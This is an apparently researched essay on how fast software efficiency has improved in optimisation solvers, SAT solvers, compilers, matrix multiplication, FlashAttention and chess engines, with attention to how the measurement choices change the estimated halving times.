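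Bixby multiplies the average speedups between successive versions, which can produce a gap like this. Suppose a solver has four versions and is tested on three problems. Each new version cuts the time for one more problem from just over the limit of 30,000 seconds to 30 seconds. In the first comparison, only one problem counts, because neither version solved the other two, and the average speedup is 1,000. In the second, one problem is unchanged and another is 1,000 times faster, so the geometric mean is about 32. In the third, the mean is 10. The product of these averages is about 316,000, although each problem became only about 1,000 times faster.

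The figure of 68 is uncertain, because CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15 percent of the 1,852 problems within 30,000 seconds, compared with 67 percent for CPLEX 11.0. A direct comparison with a time limit can't show whether the old version would have needed a day or a century for the rest. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown argued that the time limit made Bixby's estimate conservative. The limit does lower the estimate, but multiplying the steps can raise it, and the published averages don't show which effect is larger.

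Koch and colleagues showed how much measured speedups depend on the treatment of unsolved problems. On the 240 benchmark problems of MIPLIB 2017, a public collection, they kept the solvers and the computer the same and changed only the time limit and the penalty for failing to finish. The halving times below are calculated from their speedups.

| Time limit | Time recorded for an unsolved problem | Speedup over 20 years | Halving time |
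|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 | 46 months |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 | 29 months |
| 24 hours | 10 times the limit | 1,647 | 22 months |
| 24 hours | 100 times the limit | 8,125 | 18 months |

"Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020" concludes that "any speed-up factor can be attained" by adding problems the old solvers can't solve and allowing more time. It reports the 50-fold speedup separately from the number of newly solvable problems. For 149 of the 240 problems, no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new ones took 104 seconds on average.

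Measured progress depends on how difficult the test problems are, even among those a solver can finish. Koch and colleagues say that typically a better algorithm first makes a problem solvable, then algorithms and hardware both reduce the time, and once the problem is easy, almost all further gains come from hardware. A test set of easy problems will therefore show slower progress than one that was barely solvable at the start. For example, an earlier study found that CPLEX became 12 times faster on average between 1997 and 2002, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours.

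The biggest gains came when a solver no longer had to split a problem into multiple versions. In a set of nine examples, where the speedups also include the gain from hardware, one problem went from 28,354 versions to one, and its solving time fell from 32 hours to under 3 seconds. Another still needed 192,719 versions, down from 467,454, and was solved only 57 times faster.

Koch and colleagues' 50-fold figure is biased in both directions. It is biased downward because it uses the best old solver for each problem, which sets a much higher baseline than following one company's product. On a single problem, the fastest commercial solver could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. The figure is biased upward because developers had tuned the new solvers on MIPLIB problems. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores, while the old mixed integer ones used one, so some of the speedup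 comes from better use of hardware rather than fewer operations.

Among the solver records, the closest match to the 16-month halving time for image classifiers is Koch and colleagues' 43 months, rather than Bixby's 13. Koch's figure covers only problems that old and new solvers could both finish, and AlexNet and the later networks likewise all reached the target accuracy. On this comparison, image classifiers improved more than twice as fast as mixed integer solvers, although the years differ. Hernandez and Brown recognised that their measure leaves out a great deal, because it begins only once some network has reached the target. They thought that making a new result possible at all might be worth a factor of 100 or more.

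### SAT solvers

SAT has better records than most fields because researchers hold regular competitions, in which all entrants run on the same hardware. Grace analysed the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which produced 190,074 running times on 3,015 problems. Some problems came from industry, some were handmade puzzles, and others were random and near the limit of what solvers could do. Solvers got 5 to 15 percent faster each year, so running times halved roughly every 5 to 14 years.

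Progress on individual problems was very uneven, which these averages don't show. Many industrial and handmade problems appeared in more than one contest, and the organisers publish them, so developers could have tuned their solvers to these problems. That would exaggerate the gains, which are small anyway. Developers couldn't have done this with the random problems, which were new each time, but four years is a short period over which to measure progress.

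Bixby asked his audience whether they would rather solve a mixed integer problem with current software on a 1991 computer or with 1991 software on a current computer. By his figures, the newer software on the 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) made this kind of comparison on real machines, over a span of twenty years.

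The software team consisted of three solvers from 2016 and 2019, running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. The hardware team consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003, running on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The researchers borrowed old machines from friends and colleagues and had to search for old programs, some of which had survived without source code.

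| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

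The tie also allows a rough estimate of the halving time. Both teams reached the same result in the same time per problem, so the old software needed more computation than the new software by about the same factor as the new computer was faster than the old one. Koch and colleagues found that a modern desktop was about 20 times faster than a somewhat faster Pentium III. If a similar factor applies here, the computation needed for SAT halved about every four and a half years, which is close to the fast end of Grace's range.

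*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the time leap challenge as evidence that algorithms have been as important as hardware. But the result depends heavily on which solvers and problems were tested. The hardware team's solvers all used *clause learning*, in which the program adds a new condition after each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake. Fichte and colleagues tried some solvers without this technique and left them out because they did so badly. On the 2019 computer, satz (1998) solved 9 problems and SATO (2000) solved 19. A hardware team of those two would have lost by a wide margin, although both are closer in age to the 1999 computer than siege is.

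The problems also had to suit the old machine, and Fichte and colleagues rejected the newer competition sets partly because some files were too large for it. Like Koch and colleagues' 50-fold figure, the comparison therefore leaves out problems that only modern solvers on modern machines can handle, where software progress may have been greatest.

Old and new solvers also gained very different amounts from newer hardware. Grasp solved only three more problems on a computer twenty years newer, while MapleSat19 solved 118 more. MapleSat19 had won the main SAT contest of 2019, yet on the old computer it solved fewer problems than siege solved on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned MapleSat19 for modern processors. Even when old and new programs run on the same machine, the speedup measured there can therefore be quite different on another machine.

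### Graphics processors and solvers written by AI

According to Koch and colleagues, in 2020 none of the leading linear or mixed integer solvers used graphics processors, the chips used to train most neural networks. These chips are best at dense tables of numbers, whereas the tables in optimisation problems are almost entirely zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), however, reports increasingly effective use of graphics processors for linear programming, and cites 2021 work by Applegate and others. That work uses a *first-order method*, which approaches the answer through a long series of simple multiplications. The simplex algorithm instead has to solve a system of equations at each step, which is much harder to divide among the thousands of small processors on a graphics chip.

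The same survey puts the total speedup of mixed integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including gains from faster hardware. Different scoring rules could produce most of that spread. Multiplying the speedups in Koch and colleagues' time-limit experiment by their hardware factor of 20 gives a range from about 700 to about 160,000.

Gains from graphics processors are hard to include in a record of efficiency progress. The usual test needs a machine that runs both programs well, and a simplex solver can't make good use of a graphics processor. Comparing the new method on a graphics processor with the old method on an ordinary one mixes hardware gains with software gains. Counting operations can give a different result, because a first-order method may perform more of them and still finish sooner, which would be a step backwards by the definition of efficiency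 progress.

Language models have also begun to write SAT solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a system called SATLUTION that started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. One language model planned changes and another edited the code, which was tens of thousands of lines long. After each round, the system checked that the solver's answers were correct, timed the solver on the 2024 competition problems, and used the results to plan the next round.

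After 70 rounds, the researchers tested the best solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which the system had never used. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, the top three AI-written solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. The human-written gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. (Their official totals were 327 and 321 because the competition used different hardware.) In the researchers' test, the best AI-written solver therefore beat the gold medallist by 13 problems, compared with a gap of 3 between the two medallists.

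These counts don't translate directly into a halving time, since one extra solved problem may reflect a small speedup or a huge one. But the test was fairer than many in this field, because the problems were new to the system and the researchers had no part in choosing them.

Yu and colleagues report that the system improved rapidly in the first five to ten rounds, as it combined the strengths of the original solvers, and more slowly after that. It took about 50 rounds to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems. Human guidance also mattered, since versions of the system without an initial set of written rules did consistently worse.

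The system timed each solver on 400 problems, using a cluster of 800 processor nodes. At the competition's limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, a full test of one solver could take up to 556 hours of processor time. Solver research, like neural network research, can therefore need large amounts of compute for experiments.

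## Compilers and everyday software

Solver developers compete on speed because their customers pay for it. People choose most other software for its features, and its efficiency tends to improve slowly or get worse.

### Proebsting's law

A *compiler* translates a program from the language its programmer used into instructions for a processor. An optimising compiler also tries to make those instructions run faster, for example by doing a calculation once where the original program repeats it. In 1998, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting suggested that advances in optimisation double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4 percent a year. This claim, known as Proebsting's law, is a much slower counterpart to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months.

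*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains where the estimate came from. Proebsting proposed compiling a program with optimisation on, compiling it again with optimisation off, and dividing the running times. If the ratio is about 4 and compiler research has lasted 36 years, speed has doubled twice, or once every 18 years. Proebsting picked the 4 and the 36 to arrive at 18, so the law was partly a joke.

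Scott then ran the experiment on 17 standard test programs. On average, optimisation made the eight everyday programs, such as a file compressor, 3.3 times faster and the nine scientific programs 8.1 times faster. The compiler for the everyday programs did some optimising even with the option off, so the 3.3 figure understates the gain. For the scientific programs, Scott compared a free compiler without optimisation against the manufacturer's published results, so the 8.1 figure may overstate the gain by including differences between the two compilers.

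This kind of ratio also can't show when the gains came. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, compared versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020 on the same 3D graphics library and the same computer. Code compiled with the newer version was mostly 10 to 20 percent faster, while Proebsting's law predicts about 50 percent.

| Comparison | Years | Speedup | Halving time |
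|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption | 36 | 4 | 18 years |
| Scott, everyday programs | 45 | 3.3 | 26 years |
| Scott, scientific programs | 45 | 8.1 | 15 years |
| LLVM, 2010 and 2020 | 10 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 39 to 75 years |

The post calls its own test unscientific, and programmers had already tuned the library by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. Still, all these halving times are far longer than those for solvers.

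One reason is that a compiler has to preserve what the program does. It can make a slow sorting method run more efficiently, but it normally can't substitute a better method, and such substitutions produced the largest gains among textbook algorithms.

Programmers also use some of the gain to write in more convenient languages at an acceptable speed. *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome* points out that modern high-level languages rely on the optimiser to remove the overhead of their convenient features, and that hand-tuned code costs more to maintain. Tests that compile the same old program twice don't measure this benefit. Proebsting thought researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity. *Yannis's Law*, a reply to Proebsting's Law, proposes that this productivity doubles every six years, though it is meant more as a provocation than a prediction.

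### Wirth's law

In 1995, the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." He credited the remark to someone called Reiser, but programmers now call it Wirth's law. Most of his evidence was about size. Around 1970, a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes of memory, and by 1995 editors needed 100 times as much to do what Wirth considered much the same job. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* repeats the complaint about size for today's much larger programs.

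This law's claim about speed is testable, although Wirth described such laws as "neither provable nor refutable". If the claim is true, a new program on a new computer should take longer to do the same task than the old program did on an old computer.

Randall Kennedy ran such a test for the magazine InfoWorld in 2008. According to Laptop Retrospective, Microsoft Office 2007 on a typical 2007 computer ran at half the speed of Office 2000 on a typical 2000 computer. If processors sped up by 32 percent a year in between, the long-run average that Sherry and Thompson used, the 2007 computer would have been about seven times faster, and Office 2007 would have needed about 14 times as much computation for the same task. The computation needed would have doubled every 22 months, so Office would have lost efficiency at nearly the pace at which image classifiers gained it.

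This is one test of one product, so it is a weak basis for a general law. The LLVM comparison shows a milder slowdown. With optimisation on, the 2020 compiler took 2.2 times as long as the 2010 version to compile the same library on the same machine. Wirth's law would hold here only if computers had become less than 2.2 times faster over that decade. The longer compile time also produced faster code. With optimisation off, the newer compiler was only 13 percent slower.

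So there is evidence that some software has become less efficient, but not that software in general slows down faster than hardware speeds up.

### From six hours to under half a second

If programmers neglect efficiency for long enough, large gains remain available. Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT made this argument in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 article in Science about where faster computing will come from as Moore's law ends. Leiserson's team expected progress from hardware architecture, software and algorithms, according to a summary by Li and colleagues. Their best-known example is multiplying two matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000. According to an interview with MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, the time fell from about six hours for a simple Python program to less than half a second, a roughly 60,000-fold speedup.

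MIT also teaches the example in a course on fast software. The timings below come from a lecture in that course, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025), and vary somewhat between runs and machines. The last column gives the share of the computer's maximum arithmetic speed that each version achieved.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
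| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation on | 55 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Work spread over 18 processor cores | 3.0 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Grids split into small blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 | 13% |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand, and other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8 | 42% |

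The last version is 53,000 times faster than the first, but every version does the same 2 × 4,096³ (about 137 billion) multiplications and additions.

The steps remove waiting and work other than the arithmetic itself. Python interprets each statement again every time it runs, so the processor carries out many instructions for each useful multiplication. Java avoids much of this overhead, and C avoids more. Changing the order of the loops lets the program use numbers in the order they are stored in memory, so the processor finds them more often in its *cache*, a small, fast memory nearby, and spends less time waiting. Splitting the grids into blocks helps for the same reason. A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once, which reduces the number of instructions but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Spreading the work over 18 cores lets them share it, but the total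 amount of work stays the same.

Strassen's method, by contrast, reduces the arithmetic. Applied recursively down to single numbers, it would need about a fifth as many multiplications for grids of this size, but more additions. An analyst who counted operations would record Strassen's method as progress but not the 53,000-fold speedup.

The speedup also depends on a very poor starting point. Intel's professionally tuned library took 0.41 seconds, so a programmer who already used it had almost nothing to gain. The final version ran at 42 percent of peak speed, so it could become at most 2.4 times faster on this machine without a method that needs fewer operations. Chen warns that most programs have less room to improve than matrix multiplication. Even here, the compiler's contribution was fairly modest. Its two steps together gave about a sixfold gain, and the first step alone gave a gain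 close to Scott's average of 3.3 for everyday programs.

### FlashAttention and what FLOP counts leave out

The same distinction applies to neural networks. In a Transformer's *attention* step, the network compares every piece of a text with every other piece, producing an N-by-N table of scores for a text of N pieces. Standard programs write the whole table to the graphics chip's main memory and read it back several times. The chip does arithmetic much faster than it can move data to and from that memory, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

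*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the table. It loads small blocks of the input into fast memory on the chip and processes each one there. This lets it turn each row of scores into weights that add up to 1 without holding the whole row at once. It keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and rescales its earlier partial results as each new block arrives, so the answer is exact. When training needs the table again to work out how to adjust the network, FlashAttention recomputes it, which is quicker than fetching it from memory.

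Dao and colleagues timed attention for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on one type of chip:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention was 5.7 times faster even though it performed 13 percent more operations. If efficiency progress were measured in FLOP, it would count as slightly less efficient.

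An algorithm can also use fewer FLOPs without running faster. Before 2022, researchers had published many approximate forms of attention whose operation counts grow much more slowly with text length than those of standard attention. Dao and colleagues observe that many of these were no faster in practice because their designers focused on reducing operations and gave little thought to memory.

The gain for a whole training run is smaller than the gain for attention alone, and it depends on what the run is compared with. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times faster than two widely used programs did, but beat the speed record for training BERT, another language model, by only 15 percent.

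A chip's peak speed limits gains of this kind. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that the second version of FlashAttention reached 50 to 73 percent of one chip's peak speed, and the third reached 85 percent on a newer chip. Going from 85 percent to the peak would increase speed by less than a fifth. New chips reopen the gap because programmers have to rewrite the routine to suit them. It is hard to separate the contributions of hardware and software, since the rewrite helps little without the new chip, which needs the rewrite to reach its potential.

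AI systems now do some of this rewriting. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote attention routines for two recent generations of Nvidia chips. A program checked each attempt for correct outputs and timed it, and people steered the agent with short questions, such as whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. The agent's routines were on average 1.16 times as fast as the third version of FlashAttention and 1.46 times as fast as the fourth, but only 1.10 times as fast as the fourth on a set of sizes taken from real use. The agent made about 11,500 tool calls and received 162 human messages. Those messages seem to have helped a great deal, because an earlier agent with more tools and no human guidance had stalled at half the speed of the third version.

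These routines produce the same results as FlashAttention and gain their speed mainly from better use of the chip, so a FLOP-based record would again show little or no gain.

### Do incentives explain the difference?

A common explanation for these contrasts is that efficiency improves where computation is the main cost and stagnates where programmers' time is the main cost. A 15 percent reduction saves $15 million on a $100 million computing bill, enough to pay for a large team of engineers. On a $10,000 bill it saves $1,500, which pays for perhaps a day or two of one engineer's time.

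The history of programming fits this fairly well. Chen recalls that programmers of the 1960s and 1970s routinely tuned their code because many programs would not otherwise fit on the limited machines of the time. Processors then improved so quickly until about 2004 that waiting for the next one often made more sense than tuning, and prominent computer scientists warned against optimising too early. When clock speeds stopped rising, tuning became worthwhile again. Attention routines are another example. Oliaro and colleagues say that the best ones take expert teams months for each type of chip, an effort that makes sense only because so much computing depends on them.

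The combined time that users of office software spend waiting may well be worth more than the developers' salaries, but that loss falls on the customers rather than on the company that pays the salaries. Wirth mainly blamed time pressure for inefficient software, since the first product on the market usually beats a better one that arrives later. Efficiency gains therefore depend on whether the people who could improve the software also bear the cost of running it, or can charge for making it faster. Solver vendors can charge for speed and AI companies pay for their own training runs, so both have a financial reason to improve efficiency.

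The explanation fits compilers less well. An improvement to a widely used compiler speeds up a vast number of programs, and skilled people have worked on compilers since the 1950s, yet the gains have been a few percent a year. Linear programming is also hard to explain, because its standard algorithms almost stopped improving after 2004 although customers were still paying for speed. Incentives can explain why people put in effort, but progress also depends on how much room for improvement is left. People who already know that a field progressed quickly can also easily conclude that computation must have been its main cost.

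AI-written code may provide a better test. If coding agents make programming much cheaper, it should become worthwhile to tune software that nobody bothered to tune before, and everyday programs should become more efficient. If they don't, the cost of programmers' time was probably not the main obstacle.

This is a reason for forecasters to compare machine learning with fields where developers have a strong incentive to save computation, such as solvers, rather than with office software. They should choose the fields by this criterion before looking at rates of progress, and keep those that qualify even if their progress was slow. Compiler developers have this incentive, but compilers are more like attention routines than training methods. Compilers and attention routines must both deliver the same result as before, whereas a researcher can change the whole network to train an image classifier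 with less computation, as long as it reaches the target accuracy.

The comparison also needs matching units. Solver speedups are measured in running time, so they include better use of the machine, while the 44-fold reduction since AlexNet is in operations only. If, over those seven years, programmers had also doubled the share of a chip's peak speed that training used, running time on a fixed chip would have fallen 88-fold, halving every 13 months instead of every 15.

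## Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Progress in chess engines is better documented than progress in any other kind of software, because the task has stayed the same. Solver developers and image recognition researchers move on to harder problems when the old ones become easy, but an engine from 2026 can still play one from 1994 under the same rules.

Chess players measure strength with *Elo* ratings. The difference D between two ratings predicts the score of a match, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half:

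expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 percent. The formula can also convert a score into a lead. In the Stockfish team's example, an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 scores 58.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from lists with different opponents are hard to compare.

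The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list goes back to machines from 1984. By 2021 it covered 155,019 games by 397 computers, according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress on this list up to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. Some old engines still run. Hippke could test a version of Rebel, which won the world computer championship in 1992, because its programmer had adapted it to the interface that modern engines use.

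Stockfish's developers publish their test results too. In July 2025 they checked that removing some constants from the code wouldn't weaken the engine. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250724-0756* (2025) lists 317,280 short games and 174,816 longer ones for this small change. Few fields record their research in such detail. Epoch AI used Stockfish data to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, at 0.83.

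### From rating points to computation

To compare chess with other fields, a researcher has to turn rating points into a saving of computation. This takes an estimate of how many points an engine gains when its computer becomes twice as fast. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that the engine beat a copy of itself by 218 points when it had eight minutes for the game and the copy had one. Eight times as much time is three doublings, so each doubling was worth about 73 points. The conversion is then:

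number of halvings = rating gain ÷ points per doubling

saving = 2^(number of halvings)

In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 (September 2024) led Stockfish 14 (July 2021) by 164 points. At 73 points per halving of computation, that lead equals 2.25 halvings, so Stockfish 17 should need about 4.8 times less computation to play as well as Stockfish 14. Over the 38 months between the releases, this gives a halving time of about 17 months.

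The developers also measured the saving directly, by giving the older version more time until the two played about equally well. The table compares the two methods. For ten-second games it uses 131 points per doubling, a figure derived from the project's own tests at that speed. The "lopsided" openings give one side an advantage, which makes draws less common.

| Time for the game | Openings | Lead of Stockfish 17 | Saving by conversion | Saving measured directly |
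|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Lopsided | 165 | 2.4 | about 6 |
| 10 seconds | Ordinary | 108 | 1.8 | about 6 |
| 1 minute | Lopsided | 164 | 4.8 | about 16 |
| 1 minute | Ordinary | 72 | 2.0 | about 16 |

The conversion gives very different results for the same two engines, depending on the openings, and all of them are too low. One reason is that the figure of 73 points doesn't fit this match. In one-minute games with lopsided openings, Stockfish 14 gained only about 39 points against Stockfish 17 from each doubling of its time. Newer versions also benefit less from extra time. A 20 percent difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15, so a rating point now corresponds to more computation than it used to.

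The direct figures imply that the computation needed halved every 15 months in ten-second games and every nine or ten months in one-minute games. But the sixteenfold saving is an extrapolation, because the largest handicap in the published data is eightfold, and Stockfish 17 still led by 46 points with that handicap.

The savings are far larger when measured by search depth. Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to search 49 half-moves ahead from the starting position. But modern engines skip most of the possible moves along the way, so two engines that reach the same depth don't necessarily play equally well. This makes the ratio a poor measure of efficiency at a fixed level of play.

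### Half hardware, half software

The best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over the four decades before the 2013 survey. Grace attributed roughly half of this gain to faster hardware.

The estimate depends on how much a doubling in speed improves an engine's rating, and Grace found several conflicting figures for this. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of the engine Belle against each other and found that each extra level of search added about 200 points. Searching one level deeper required a machine about six times as fast, so a doubling in speed added about 77 points. The gains shrank above a rating of 2,000, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980. Users of chess forums estimated that a doubling adds 60 points.

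A third estimate comes from 2008, when the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average rating rose by 120 points. After subtracting estimates for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the doubling of speed.

Hardware's estimated share of the rating gains depends heavily on which of these figures is used. If processors sped up by 32 percent a year, the average that Sherry and Thompson used, speed doubled every two and a half years, and ratings rose by 125 points in each of those periods. Hardware's share would then be about 60 percent with Belle's figure, about half with the forum figure, and at most a quarter with the Swedish one.

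The rating lists also have problems. The Swedish association introduced its new computers at about the same time as Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger engine, so it is unclear how much of the jump in its ratings came from each. Two other lists that hadn't changed their hardware also show a jump, which suggests that the engine accounts for part of the Swedish one. On one of those two lists, all the top engines lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, although the previous year's programs were still available. Grace put this down to a change in the rating method.

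Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is the unit of handicap between unequal players). A sixfold increase in speed gave about 260 points in the middle of the range and much less at higher levels. Grace again attributed about half of the progress to hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of five fields including chess, likewise finds that progress depends on growing computing power.

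### Adapting to bigger computers

Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that developers design new engines for the computers of their day, so some improvements may help only on fast machines. Splitting progress into hardware and software ignores this possibility because it assumes that the two contribute separately.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine would run on old hardware, and the new engine would get less and less computation until the two played equally well. This would measure improvements that work even on old machines. In the second, the new engine would run on new hardware, and the old engine would get more and more computation until it caught up. This would also include the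 gains from adapting to bigger computers. Christiano gave hypothetical savings in computation of 100 times for the first match and 10,000 times for the second.

The first number is the one to use for forecasting what better software can do on its own. If hardware stopped improving, developers could still find methods that save computation on existing machines, but they would no longer get the extra gains that appear only when engines can search further. A forecast based on the second number would count those gains as software progress, although they need faster hardware. This matters particularly for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition takes place on fixed hardware.

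In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested a new engine, Stockfish 8, at low speeds. It reached Garry Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a 1994 desktop computer, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Hippke repeated the experiment with better documentation in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), halving the engine's computation twelve times. The table groups the results.

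| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 |

The usual figure of about 70 points per doubling is therefore right for only part of the range. Hardware's share of progress also varies, because the same speedup adds many more points to a weak engine than to a strong one.

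Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. A good home computer became only eight times faster over those years, which raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That was half of the 379-point gap between the versions on an independent rating list, but only 30 percent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers had measured by playing versions against each other, a method that exaggerates differences.

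Rebel 6 was so much weaker than modern engines that Hippke's first overnight match of 1,000 games produced no draws. In a later match on rented servers, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest. By this estimate, about 200 times as much computation raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, or 23 percent of the gap between Rebel on a 1994 computer and Stockfish on a 2020 one. Rebel needed about 800 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 for an even match.

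Christiano focused mainly on Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion. Stockfish 8 could have matched Fritz's 1995 performance with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have reduced the cost of that performance by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore contributed more than software at the 1995 level of performance. Christiano thought software looked far more important at the 2015 level, because more computation could barely bring the old engines up to it.

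| Engines | Conditions | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 (2016) | Fritz's original level of play | 50 | 45 months |
| Rebel 6 (1994) and Stockfish 13 (2021) | Rebel on a modern computer | 800 | 33 months |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) and 13 (2021) | Games of 30 seconds or less | 32 | 19 months |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) and 17 (2024) | Ten-second games | 6 | 15 months |
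| Stockfish 14 (2021) and 17 (2024) | One-minute games | 16 | 9 to 10 months |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for adaptation because they compare the same engines. Giving both sides six times as much time raised the saving from 6 to 16. Chess engines thus show scale-dependent improvement, as the Transformer does compared with the LSTM. The other rows also differ in date and in how much work went into the engines, so adaptation can't explain all of the variation.

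The figure for Fritz may understate software progress. Developers have had little reason to tune engines for 1995 computers, and Hippke thought an adapted version of Stockfish 8 might run a few times more efficiently on them. Old machines also had less memory for storing positions the engine had already examined, but this seems to matter less than speed. Stockfish's developers found that cutting this store from 64 megabytes to one lowered the engine's rating by about 48 points in one-minute games.

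### The switch to neural networks

An engine has two main parts. The *search* works through possible moves and replies, and the *evaluation* assigns a value to the positions it reaches. For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, as a formula based on chess concepts. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained it on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", and programmers first used the method in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

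The network is practical because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can keep most of the previous calculation and update the rest. When the developers turned this shortcut off in a later version, Stockfish examined 46 percent fewer positions per second and lost about 68 rating points.

Even with the shortcut, the network took longer than the old formula. It roughly halved the search speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but its better evaluations more than made up for this. The developers' tests showed a gain of at least 80 Elo points, and *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* (Copeland) reported 100. For Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) reported a gain of about 130 points over Stockfish 11. At 73 points per doubling, a 130-point gain is a saving of about 3.5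 times. In the developers' own tournament of five-second games, the gain was between 174 and 217 points, depending on the openings. With the openings that gave 174, the previous four releases had gained an average of 58 points each.

Counting positions instead of time would overstate this improvement by about a factor of two, because each position now took twice as much work.

The hand-written evaluation soon fell far behind. The developers removed it in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to the project's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

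### Progress in 2025 and 2026

In the tournament of five-second games, Stockfish gained about 58 points a year between version 7 in January 2016 and version 11 in January 2020. It gained 222 points in the 19 months between version 12 in September 2020 and version 15 in April 2022, or about 140 a year. The neural network therefore brought faster progress for a while, as well as the initial jump.

Recent gains have been smaller. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 46 points between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18. NextChessMove dates those releases to 6 September 2024 and 31 January 2026, which makes the gain about 33 points a year. Stockfish 19 added up to 44 more later in 2026, for a total of up to 90 points in at most 27 months, or about 40 a year.

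If doubling the speed adds 73 rating points, the computation needed halved about every 22 months over this period. If it adds 39, as it did for Stockfish 14 in the match against version 17, the halving time is about 12 months. Both figures are rough because the announced gains are maximums. Efficiency gains may also have slowed less than rating gains, since top engines now draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position, which leaves less room for improvements to raise their ratings.

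### Is chess still a separate field?

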